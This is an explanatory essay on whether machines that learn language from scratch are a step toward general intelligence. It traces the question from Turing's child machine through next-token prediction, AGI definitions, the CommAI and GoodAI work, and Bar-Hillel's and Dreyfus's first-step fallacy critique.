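# Is a machine that learns language from scratch a step toward general intelligence?

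## What the claim is and what its terms mean

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems that handle human language start without a dictionary or grammar and learn both from examples. Some researchers consider this a step toward general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others hold that skill in one domain, including language, does not transfer to others. The argument dates to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that engineers build a mind like a child's and educate it.

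Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a machine that could pass for a human in a written conversation. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly to save labour. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people might write an adult mind in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought a child's mind would take less time to program. He compared it to a new notebook, "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that schooling would supply the rest. He didn't expect anyone to design a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again.

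Part of the schooling would be reward and punishment. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and a punishment signal less likely. Turing tried this on one machine and did not consider the experiment a success. He also saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it. So the machine also needed a plain channel through which the teacher could give orders in some language, which makes language a teaching tool in this part of the proposal.

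Language appears as something to teach the machine only on the last page of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where Turing asks what to teach first. He wrote that many people favoured chess, but that one could also give the machine good sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both, a much more modest position than the claim now in dispute.

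### Learning by prediction

Two years earlier Turing had described networks of simple units with largely random connections, which training would then organise. Today's neural networks are distant relatives. Their adjustable parts are numbers, the weights, which fix how strongly each unit acts on the next. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text or speech from what came before. The pieces are tokens, usually words or parts of words. Training goes like this:

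1. The weights start at random values. Nothing in them concerns English or any other language.
2. The network receives a stretch of real text, say "Good", and gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. With random weights the guess is close to uniform, so on a list of 50,000 tokens each gets about one chance in 50,000.
3. The training program checks which token in fact came next, say "morning", and computes an error. The usual measure is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. In base 2, one chance in 50,000 costs about 15.6 bits and an even chance costs 1 bit.
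4. The program works out, by calculus, how a small change in each weight would have altered the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Then it moves on to more text, and repeats the cycle a very large number of times. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is the average error per token:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the actual token xₜ, given everything before it. The text needs no labels, because it already contains the next token. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) give the example "Good morning" in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* and point out that learning this pair takes little more than knowing which word tends to follow which. Predicting the last line of a proof or the culprit in a detective story presumably takes more, and the two sides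 disagree about how much more.

Developers call this long opening phase pre-training. They then give the model a relatively small amount of training on worked examples, such as examples of summarising a document. Lupyan and colleagues stress that this later training depends on a large enough pre-trained model. Developers often add reinforcement learning, a modern form of Turing's reward and punishment. The system tries answers or actions, a person or a scoring program marks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. Turing's point about information helps to explain why reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. A correct answer to a long mathematics problem may earn a single mark for thousands of tokens, whereas prediction gives a correction at every token. A network with random weights would also almost never produce an answer worth rewarding.

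Developers ordinarily freeze the weights when training ends, whereas Turing's child machine would have kept learning. Anything new a user tells the finished system affects its answers only while the text remains in the input.

### Degrees of "from scratch"

A machine learns language from scratch when it starts from random settings, with no built-in vocabulary, grammar or word categories. Real systems meet this description to different degrees. Turing allowed for a range of designs, from a child machine kept as simple as possible to one with a complete system of logical inference built in.

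The most common form of help is a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. A tokenizer typically builds its list of tokens by counting which strings of letters recur, so nobody has to supply a grammar. But the network no longer has to discover that language divides into recurring chunks, as an infant listening to unbroken speech must. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) used both BERT, which came with a ready-made vocabulary, and ELMo, which instead worked from single characters and could form representations of words absent from its training data.

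Written text itself helps a system learn language, because someone has already turned sound into letters, added spaces and full stops, and removed coughs and false starts. A system that learns from clean transcripts therefore skips the problem of hearing. Researchers may also arrange the text into a curriculum, with short, simple sentences before long ones. They also choose the architecture, the plan by which the units connect, usually after trying many and keeping what works.

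Lupyan and colleagues think that choosing an architecture does not build in knowledge of language. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has no machinery specific to language, and researchers have also used it to classify images and simulate the development of chicks. This is fair evidence that the transformer contains no hidden grammar, but weaker evidence that it is neutral, since a design can suit long sequences with connections between distant parts, such as sentences, without containing any rule of English.

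Machine-learning papers often use "from scratch" in a second, confusing sense, to mean "without pre-training". Yogatama and colleagues gave a transformer of BERT's design random weights and trained it only on a set of almost 90,000 reading-comprehension questions. After 500,000 training steps, it scored 14.9 out of 100 on a measure of overlap between its answers and the correct ones, while the pre-trained BERT scored 86.5. BERT's weights had also started out random, but it had already learned from a great deal of text before training on the questions. The gap therefore measures how much earlier exposure to text helps, and is not evidence that a learner needs built-in grammar. According to Lupyan and colleagues, large language models are exposed to orders of magnitude more language than any person is.

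### Three readings of "stepping stone"

In this debate, a stepping stone is an achievement that brings general intelligence closer. People who call language learning a stepping stone may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily bear on the others.

The claim may mean that language is a necessary part of general intelligence. It would be supported if systems or people who lack language but are otherwise well equipped did badly across many kinds of reasoning. A broadly capable system that never learned a language would count against it, as would a person who lost language and kept every other ability. For machines, Lupyan and colleagues describe the most direct test, which is to train some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then compare them on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They predict that the language-free networks would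 manage the kinds of intelligence found in animals but struggle with analogy, with working out what other people believe, and with learning many skills unrelated to survival. Even a clear result in their favour would not show that a machine that has learned language is close to general intelligence, because it could still lack other necessary parts.

People who make the claim may instead mean that the method is what matters. On this view, starting with random weights and training a network to predict a great deal of data will lead to general intelligence if people extend the method to larger networks and to images, sound and action, and language is just where the method worked early. Evidence would favour this view if the same procedure, with little redesign, kept widening what systems can do, especially on tasks unlike those in training. Evidence would count against it if gains levelled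 off as networks and data grew, or if every new domain needed its own invention. No single success can settle the matter, because the view is a forecast about a trend. It is also unclear what counts as the same method, since developers keep adding to it, for example with reinforcement learning, and nobody has fixed how much they may add before it stops being the method that learned language.

The remaining possibility is that language is the means by which a machine learns everything else. Turing's channel for giving orders was a small version of this. Lupyan and colleagues defend a larger one, in which a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out and a learner can adopt. Their example is number words, which nearly everyone learns easily although hardly anyone could invent them. People who lack these words have trouble with exact quantities even when they live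 among people who count. If this reading is right, training on language should improve performance on non-language tasks more than a comparable amount of other training would, and a system should learn a new task faster from an explanation than from trial and error. It would count against this reading if the gains were only verbal, for example if a system kept getting better at answering questions about pouring water but no better at predicting or controlling a real jug.

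Suppose an adult loses language after a stroke and still reasons well. This would be evidence against the claim that a general mind needs language as a working part. It would barely weaken the claim that language is a means of learning, because this person had language throughout the years when the learning took place. Lupyan and colleagues make a similar reply to neuroscientists who find that the brain's language regions are not active during nonverbal tasks.

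### What counts as general intelligence

Testing whether such a machine is a step toward general intelligence requires a definition of general intelligence. Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Definitions since then have differed in what they emphasize.

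Some definitions of intelligence emphasize breadth. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the best-known of these, from Legg and Marcus Hutter, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which a system may master a family of related tasks such as board games, then several different domains, then most domains of human thought, and finally all of them. The claim that a machine is a step toward general intelligence needs something like this scale, because there can be no steps if every system is simply either narrow or general.

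Others add the level of performance. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the "Levels of AGI", classifies AI systems in a table by breadth and performance, and measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" general system would match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The table includes examples of both of Turing's starting points, chess and English. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, is rated superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT, as of 2023, is classed as general but rated only "Emerging", the lowest rank above no AI at all.

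AlphaZero shows that learning from scratch is not enough for breadth. It too began with random weights, knew only the rules, and improved by playing against itself, but the games it learned chess from covered no other subject. Language models learn from text about medicine, law, cookery and nearly everything else. Their breadth may have come from that range of subjects and owed little to the use of language.

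Another group of definitions is based on how fast a system learns something new. *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares Pei Wang's definition with Legg and Hutter's. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter had already rejected this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which calls the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". The AI researcher François Chollet is closer to Wang. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he holds that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data.

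Yogatama and colleagues give the disagreement a concrete form. Take one model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and never improves, and another that needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%. A ranking by final score favours the slow learner, and they would rather favour the fast one. Their measure goes through the examples in order, trains the model on those so far, and adds up its errors on what comes next:

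total ≈ Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on examples 1 to i−1)

A fast learner has a small total because its large errors stop early. Extra training on other language tasks before the reading-comprehension questions barely changed BERT's final score, from 86.5 to 87.1, but cut its total from 102.4 to 31.7 thousand bits. The paper attributes part of that fall to the fact that several of the other tasks were also question answering, so the model had already learned the form of an answer. Even so, there was a large difference in learning that could not be seen from the final scores alone.

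GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how a system can satisfy one definition and fail another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-5 scored 57 in total, compared with 27 for GPT-4 two years earlier. It got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Someone who asks only for competent work over many subjects could call GPT-5 fairly general, but it fails outright if the definition requires a system to go on learning, as Turing's child would, probably because its weights are frozen after training.

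The definition of AGI can also decide the argument in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve a tenth of their score for reading and writing, so language is necessary for AGI by their definition. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but language is not a separate one. They put speech and text under "generation", together with movement, and list learning separately. Their list leaves open whether a mind could do well without language. They treat a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness, so fluency cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. Like Morris and colleagues, they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. A machine with a hand-written grammar would therefore get the same score as one that had learned its grammar from scratch, and learning from scratch matters only so far as it helps to predict what else the machine will be able to learn.

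## Arguments that learning language leads to wider intelligence

There are three main arguments for expecting a machine that learns language to go on to learn much else. The most practical is that people could then teach it by talking to it. The second is that a network can't keep getting better at predicting text unless it learns something about the things the text describes. The third is that language contains concepts that took people many generations to work out, and a machine could learn these along with the language.

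### Teaching a machine through language

Sixty-five years after Turing proposed educating a machine, three researchers at Facebook took up the idea. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, wanted to start with a program that knew almost nothing, teach it simple language in a simulated world, and leave the rest of its education to people and the internet. Their argument goes roughly like this:

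1. A machine that helps people with many tasks, including ones its developers did not foresee, must be able to learn new skills.
2. People can describe most skills in language, and have already written down a large part of what they know.
3. A machine that understands language and learns quickly can therefore pick up new skills from instructions and from reading.
4. So a machine that has learned language, and has learned how to learn, can go on to acquire most other abilities.

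The argument depends largely on the machine learning quickly, because an instruction is only useful to a machine that can turn it into a skill. Mikolov and colleagues knew this, and wanted a machine that, after mastering addition, would find subtraction no harder than a person with the same background would. Most of their plan is about how to train a machine to learn this quickly.

The simulated world resembles an old text adventure game. The program in training, the Learner, moves around a grid of cells that contains walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs. Its input and output are streams of ones and zeros. A scripted program called the Teacher sets tasks and issues rewards of 1 or −1, and another, the Environment, reports the effect of each command. This is a stricter form of learning from scratch than a language model's, because nobody cuts the stream into tokens and the Learner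 has to discover letters before it can discover words.

The lessons come in levels. The Teacher first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words, then commands such as "I move". Later it rewards a command only if it has the right effect, so a command to walk into a wall earns no reward. The Teacher then introduces names for sequences of actions. After the Learner has carried out "move and move", the Teacher says that this is called "move two times", and the Learner should eventually be able to turn left three times without further training. "Find an apple" is harder because it means moving and looking until an apple appears. If the apple appears after two steps, the Learner could take the phrase to mean "take two steps", so the Teacher has to repeat the lesson with the apple at different distances.

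At that point the Learner can start to use language to learn. The Teacher rewards it for asking how to find an apple and following the directions, which takes far less time than searching at random. Mikolov and colleagues hoped for a "snow-balling" effect, in which later tasks would need less coaching despite being harder. The Learner would need less help because it could combine skills it already had. They compared this to people taking less time to learn to use the web than to learn to spell.

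Mikolov and colleagues also considered the objection that similar work had never scaled up to real problems. In the early 1970s, for example, Terry Winograd built a program that followed English instructions in a simulated world of blocks. They answered that the builders of those systems had written in the knowledge by hand and had to write more for every extension, whereas the Learner would acquire a general ability to learn. This is a reasonable answer if an ability to learn acquired in a simulated world carries over to the real one. But they offered no evidence that it does, and they said they had no concrete proposal for how to build the Learner.

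InfoQ's *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook* (2016) reported that Facebook had released *CommAI-env*, software for lessons of this kind. Its tasks included counting, memorising lists and following directions. These look trivial to an English speaker, so the software has a mode that replaces every word with a random made-up one, to give people a sense of what the machine faces.

In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) then set four requirements for a useful general AI. It should take instructions and feedback in simple natural language, keep mastering new tasks from few examples, need less and less explicit reward, and work through an interface that carries one bit in each direction at each step. They claimed only that people could efficiently teach such a machine more advanced skills, not that it would be fully intelligent. This is more cautious than the roadmap's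 claim that its steps should together lead close to a powerful AI.

CommAI-mini, a set of sample tasks by Baroni and colleagues, uses strings of capital letters. The learner receives a rule and a string, and must say whether the string fits the rule. The string ABAB fits the rule "AB or CD". The rule "AB and CF" requires both pairs and nothing else, so ABCFABAB fits and ABAB does not. Harder levels add "not" or require the learner to write its own string. The letters change each time, so memorising answers helps little, but a learner that can handle "or" has most of what it needs to handle "and". Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no existing method could solve these tasks without an astronomical number of training examples.

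GoodAI, a company in Prague, built a public contest on the CommAI software in 2017. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, thought the CommAI-mini tasks far too hard for a learner with no prior assumptions and few rewards, so they put easier ones in front. They also gave the snowball a definition. For tasks T₁, T₂ and T₃, an agent learns gradually if

steps(T₃, after learning T₁ and T₂) < steps(T₃, from a fresh start)

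where "steps" is the number of simulation steps the agent needs to solve the task. It also had to keep its old skills. Neural networks often lose them, because training on a new task changes the weights that the old one relied on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people registered, but the organisers received only 13 submissions and named no winner. Eight of the 13 were working agents, and GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best of them completed almost 25% of the tasks. Some agents spent the full 24 hours on the first task. The jury, which included Mikolov, split $7,000 among four finalists.

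This was a poor result for the programme, but it is weak evidence about language. Feyereisl and colleagues wrote that an agent could solve the tasks without processing natural language, so the contest mostly tested whether agents could learn rules from rare rewards. GoodAI also admitted that its interface had caused needless technical trouble and that some early tasks had moved on too soon. One finalist was a software engineer who had worked on his entry in his spare time, so the scores are a poor guide to what a large laboratory could have done.

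The contest does show a gap in the argument, though. A learner can't follow a spoken correction until it understands some language, so it can't learn its first words through instruction. It has only the rewards to learn them from, and Turing had noticed that rewards carry little information. Language models avoid this problem by learning from text first, whereas the roadmap had put reading near the end of the Learner's schooling.

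The Facebook group meanwhile concentrated on recombining skills. In *Searching for general models that learn compositionally*, Baroni described attempts to freeze some of a network's weights so that it would keep what it had learned. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recombination with a set of simple navigation commands called SCAN. A person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, failed when the test required systematic recombination.

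Large language models later did much better. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a SCAN test of recombination with an ordinary prompt, and that newer ways of writing the prompt raised this to 99.7%. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompt with 8 examples of splitting a long command into short ones, and 14 examples meant to cover everything the commands could mean. The model took on a new task from these 22 examples without any change to its weights, which is close to the roadmap's goal for a trained Learner. But the people who wrote the prompt had already worked out how to split up the problem, and in the roadmap the Learner was supposed to do that itself. *From Frege to chatGPT* also reports mixed results on similar tests for models that work with images, so success in language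 may not carry over.

The evidence supports the claim that people can teach a machine new tasks through language, but gives less support to the claim that these lessons build on one another. Yogatama and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT and ELMo still needed about 40,000 examples of a new task to come close to their best scores, and that both tended to forget earlier tasks when trained on several in turn. *Evaluating Online Continual Learning with CALM* (2020) still called forgetting a major challenge. Instructions in a prompt avoid this problem but do not solve it, because the model loses the lesson when the text leaves its input.

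### Prediction as pressure to model the world

The case for prediction does not need a teacher. It goes:

1. Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction lowers its average error in predicting text.
2. What people write depends on how the world works, what they know and what they have calculated.
3. A network that keeps track of these things will therefore predict text better than one that knows only which words tend to occur together.
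4. So training on enough text produces a network that models the world, and the model is useful for other tasks too.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that q(x) is the true probability that token x comes next, and p(x) is the probability that the network gives it. The cross-entropy is

H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) · log₂ p(x)

and it splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

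H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, such as whether a coin in a story lands heads or tails, and learning cannot remove it. D(q‖p) is the extra error from the network's inaccurate probabilities, and is zero only if they are exactly right. Nobody knows q, so developers estimate the sum of the two terms from the average error per token on real text.

The running total of errors that Yogatama and colleagues use to compare fast and slow learners also measures compression, because it is the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same questions but only Alice has the answers, and they train identical copies of a model on the answers as she sends them. For each answer, Alice sends just enough for Bob to recover it from his copy's prediction, which takes about −log₂ p bits if the model gave that answer probability p. Better predictions make her message shorter. A network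 that predicts well has therefore found regularities in the data, and the argument is that in human writing many of those regularities come from the world.

Arithmetic shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the text reads "17 + 26 =" and the next token is 43. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a network that guesses evenly among them gives 43 a probability of 1/90, an error of log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A network that can add might give 43 a probability of 0.99, an error of about 0.015 bits. Learning to add therefore reduces the error by nearly 6.5 bits on each such line.

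But such lines are rare. If their answers make up one token in 10,000, the saving averaged over the whole text is 6.5/10,000, or about 0.00065 bits per token. A grammatical rule that saves only a tenth of a bit, but on one token in ten, saves an average of 0.01 bits per token, about fifteen times as much. A small network will probably use its limited capacity for grammar and may never learn to add. A large one has room for both, and a trillion tokens of text would contain 100 million of these sums, so training does push it toward learning addition, though weakly. Developers can strengthen this push by putting more arithmetic into the training text. If the answers made up one token in 100, the average saving would rise to 0.065 bits per token.

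A network can also get half of the saving without learning to add. If it learns only that 7 and 6 give a last digit of 3, it has nine candidates left, and its error falls to about 3.2 bits. It could also memorise the answers, since only 3,240 sums of two two-digit numbers have a two-digit answer. Memorising would not work with ten-digit numbers, because there are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of them. Mikolov and colleagues had warned that a look-up table can seem to have learned a rule if the test questions overlap with the training data. Prediction favours a general rule most clearly when there are too many cases to store and they are common enough to matter.

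Lupyan and colleagues put the optimistic view in a phrase they adapt from a social media post, saying that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. That would be true of a perfect predictor. But a real network is trained through a long series of small corrections until its developers stop, and the result may be a mixture of rules, partial rules and memorised cases. The argument is a good reason to look for a model of the world inside a language model. To find out whether a particular network has one, researchers have to test it on problems that were not in its training text.

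The loss also doesn't weight predictions by how much they matter to people. A bit saved by predicting an author's spelling habits counts as much as a bit saved by predicting the right diagnosis in a medical report. Little in the argument is specific to language. A network that predicts the next frame of a video would also predict better if it learned how objects fall and collide. So if the argument works, it supports prediction as a method but leaves open whether text is the best thing to predict.

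### Language as a store of abstractions

Lupyan and colleagues think it is probably no coincidence that the recent advances in AI came from training on natural language. They argue that a learner that picks up a vocabulary also picks up ready-made concepts, such as the concepts behind number words. Language expresses these concepts compactly, and people use it to convey everything from feelings to recipes to scientific findings, so a learner has to find much of the structure behind language to get better at predicting it. They conclude that a powerful enough learner, whether a person or a machine, acquires a compressed model of the world by learning language.

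Language can describe a scene compactly. An uncompressed colour picture with a million pixels takes 24 million bits, while the sentence "The cat knocked the glass off the table." takes 320 bits in an ordinary text file. Whoever wrote the sentence has already left out the carpet and the light, divided the scene into objects and picked out the cause. A network that learns from pictures has to do all of this itself. But the sentence also leaves out the shape of the glass and how it broke, and a learner can't recover those details from it.

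Lupyan and colleagues also point out that language models acquire abilities that theorists had considered prerequisites for learning language. One is systematicity, which lets anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understand "John loves Mary". Another is pragmatic inference, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. An untrained network has neither ability, and both appear during training on text. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't need these abilities in advance, but weaker evidence that they come from the concepts stored in language, because a very large amount of data and a suitable architecture might be enough to produce them.

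They predict that systems trained without language will struggle with analogy and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. This prediction is a better way to tell these explanations apart. Nobody can see a belief, and as they point out, people mostly learn what others think by being told. Analogy depends on noticing a relation and ignoring everything else. When someone compares a company's founder to the captain of a ship, for example, words such as "leads" name the relation.

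In a fair version of the test they propose, both networks would have the same design, and the one without language might learn from silent video with no captions or signs. One of the wordless problems might show a woman who puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and a man who then moves them to a shelf. The network would have to predict where she will look when she comes back. A text-trained network would need an extra component to process the clip, which could help or hinder it. If the video network did as well as the text-trained one, that would count against the prediction. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be that it had seen few scenes about mistaken beliefs, rather than that it lacked words for them. Experiments that vary a model's training data have tested parts of this prediction, and studies of people with little or no language have done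 so less directly.

The main objection to the conclusion is that text records what people say rather than how the world is. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, and writers seldom mention obvious facts, such as that their friends have knees. Text also includes fiction, lies and mistakes, and a network trained to predict text lowers its error by reproducing them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a related objection with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns language only by listening in on messages.

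Lupyan and colleagues have a reply to this objection, though they do not state it in this form. They argue that a strong learner forced to predict text well learns both the statistics of words and the hidden structure that led people to write what they did, which they describe as "the world through human eyes". They say this structure includes causal links that many researchers thought impossible to learn by passive observation, let alone by reading. They also cite work in which language models predicted people's sensory judgments across six kinds of perception.

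The reply is strongest where many people independently describe the same thing. A false statement about water's boiling point conflicts with cookbooks, physics textbooks and instructions for kettles. A network needs less capacity to predict all of these from one consistent fact than to store each statement separately, so compression gives it some protection against individual errors. Compression doesn't protect it against mistakes that everyone makes, so a network trained only on text from before 1500 would almost certainly learn that the Sun goes round the Earth.

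The reply is also a partial concession to the objection. Lupyan and colleagues say that the learner acquires a model of the human *Umwelt*, a biological term for the world as a particular species perceives and deals with it. That may be enough for many human tasks, and many definitions of general intelligence use human adults as the standard. It is not enough for skills that depend on fine perception. For example, a machine could predict how people will compare two musical notes without being able to hear them. Mikolov and colleagues had the same worry in 2015, when they wrote that the symbols of language seem fundamentally different from the continuous world that people perceive. They proposed sending simple encodings of images through the Learner's bit channel if this turned out to be a problem. To find out what nobody has yet written down, a machine also needs a source of information other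 than text, such as a camera, a laboratory or the results of its own actions.

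## Arguments that narrow competence does not add up to a general mind

Critics of the stepping-stone claim mostly accept that machines have learned a great deal of language, but they dispute whether this shows how far off general intelligence is. Their oldest argument comes from machine translation in the 1950s, when programs improved quickly at first and researchers took this as a sign that they would solve the remaining problems.

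### The first-step fallacy

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that machine translation researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few that remained were "very hard indeed". Programs could already turn Russian or German into something that an expert reader could often use, but the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel disagreed with the many researchers who felt that a finished system was close. In June 1952 he had been, as far as he knew, the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year.

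People had also seen the programs at their best. In a famous 1954 demonstration, the linguist Léon Dostert and his colleagues had a computer translate Russian. According to Asia Times, they raised exaggerated hopes by choosing favourable sentences, and a decade later a damning official report, known as ALPAC, led to drastic funding cuts.

In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel explained how counting eliminated translations can exaggerate a program's progress. Many Russian words have several possible English translations, so a twenty-word sentence may have tens of thousands of possible versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. If there were 30,000 at first, the program has eliminated 99.7% of them, but a fifth of the words are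 still undecided. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort already spent, with a few per cent out of reach altogether. Other researchers had called this kind of mistake the "80% fallacy".

Bar-Hillel's example of a hard case is "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. English speakers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field of machine translation, thought that seeing enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for human readers because they already know how big things are. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but only the first is about a writing pen.

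Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

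The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general criticism of AI, and credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 definition. The fallacy is to claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. No tree is tall enough to reach the moon, and skill at climbing doesn't help build a rocket, even though a taller tree would bring the monkey closer.

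The fallacy leaves out a premise. A successful first step is a reason to expect that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal only if no obstacle of a new kind lies ahead. Early success can't supply this premise, because it is likely whether or not there is an obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that the path is clear and that a lack of common sense blocks it. A clear path makes success on easy sentences 95% likely. A blocked path still makes it 90% likely, because easy sentences need no common sense. After the success, the probability that the path is clear is

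0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

which is hardly more than before. But suppose a program also succeeds on many sentences like the one about the pen, and that this is 90% likely on a clear path and only 10% likely on a blocked one. Starting again from even odds, the probability rises to 0.90. A success is strong evidence only where the supposed obstacle would have caused a failure.

An argument that commits the first-step fallacy fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, a writer, evidently Dreyfus, criticised someone who wanted to end British funding for AI because earlier predictions had failed. He argued that past failures prove little unless the critic can explain why they happened where they did.

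Among versions of the stepping-stone claim, the charge applies most directly to the forecast that the method behind language models will lead to general intelligence. People who call language a means of learning other things have given a reason to expect further progress, and a critic has to show what is wrong with that reason.

### Common sense as the obstacle

Dreyfus himself attributed the failures to the programs' lack of common sense. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace the problem to successes in "micro-worlds", such as Terry Winograd's blocks program, SHRDLU. When told to put a small pyramid on a green block, SHRDLU analysed the grammar, searched its database for objects that fitted the two descriptions, and ran a routine to clear the top of the block and move the pyramid there. It worked well because its world was tiny and its database held every fact that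 could matter.

The brothers write that it then seemed researchers only had to extend the micro-worlds, combine them and make them more realistic. Around 1970 some tried to write programs that understood children's stories, and failed because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. If a girl in a story hears about a birthday party and shakes her money box, a child understands that she wants to buy a present, although the story never mentions one. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, had predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1982 he told a reporter that it was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

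SHRDLU is a clear example of a first step that led to little further progress. But it is weak evidence about machines that learn because, as Mikolov and colleagues noted, Winograd wrote its knowledge in by hand.

The critics have also made some poor guesses about which obstacles would last. In the 1960s Dreyfus took chess programs' weak play as a sign of a limit, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

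Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" meant in his sentence. Current language models do it easily. The sentence is famous enough to be in their training text, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. The networks learned the relative sizes of things while learning to predict text, so nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia. A section of Bar-Hillel's survey criticises the overestimation of statistics in translation research, but the approach that eventually worked was statistical learning from text.

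He was right that better dictionaries and hand-written rules would not overcome the obstacle. That took new methods and about half a century. But this is also some of the better evidence for the other side, because a machine that learned language did something that a leading critic had given good reasons to think impossible.

### Was GPT-3 a first step?

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that people in AI still commit the fallacy. Her examples are the reception of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's description of its question-answering system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". (Her source for the last phrase dates from 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so it probably referred to the smaller GPT-2.) *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and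 Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that covers a talk by Mitchell, summarises the fallacy as the belief that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress toward AI that works in every domain.

Part of Mitchell's evidence is that neural networks often learn shortcuts. For example, a program may have to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the sentences in its training data usually share most of their words when the answer is yes, the program can score well just by comparing words. It will then wrongly accept that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". By 2021 the best programs scored higher than people on several tests with names such as "reading comprehension", and Mitchell argues that these names encouraged people to credit the programs with the whole ability named.

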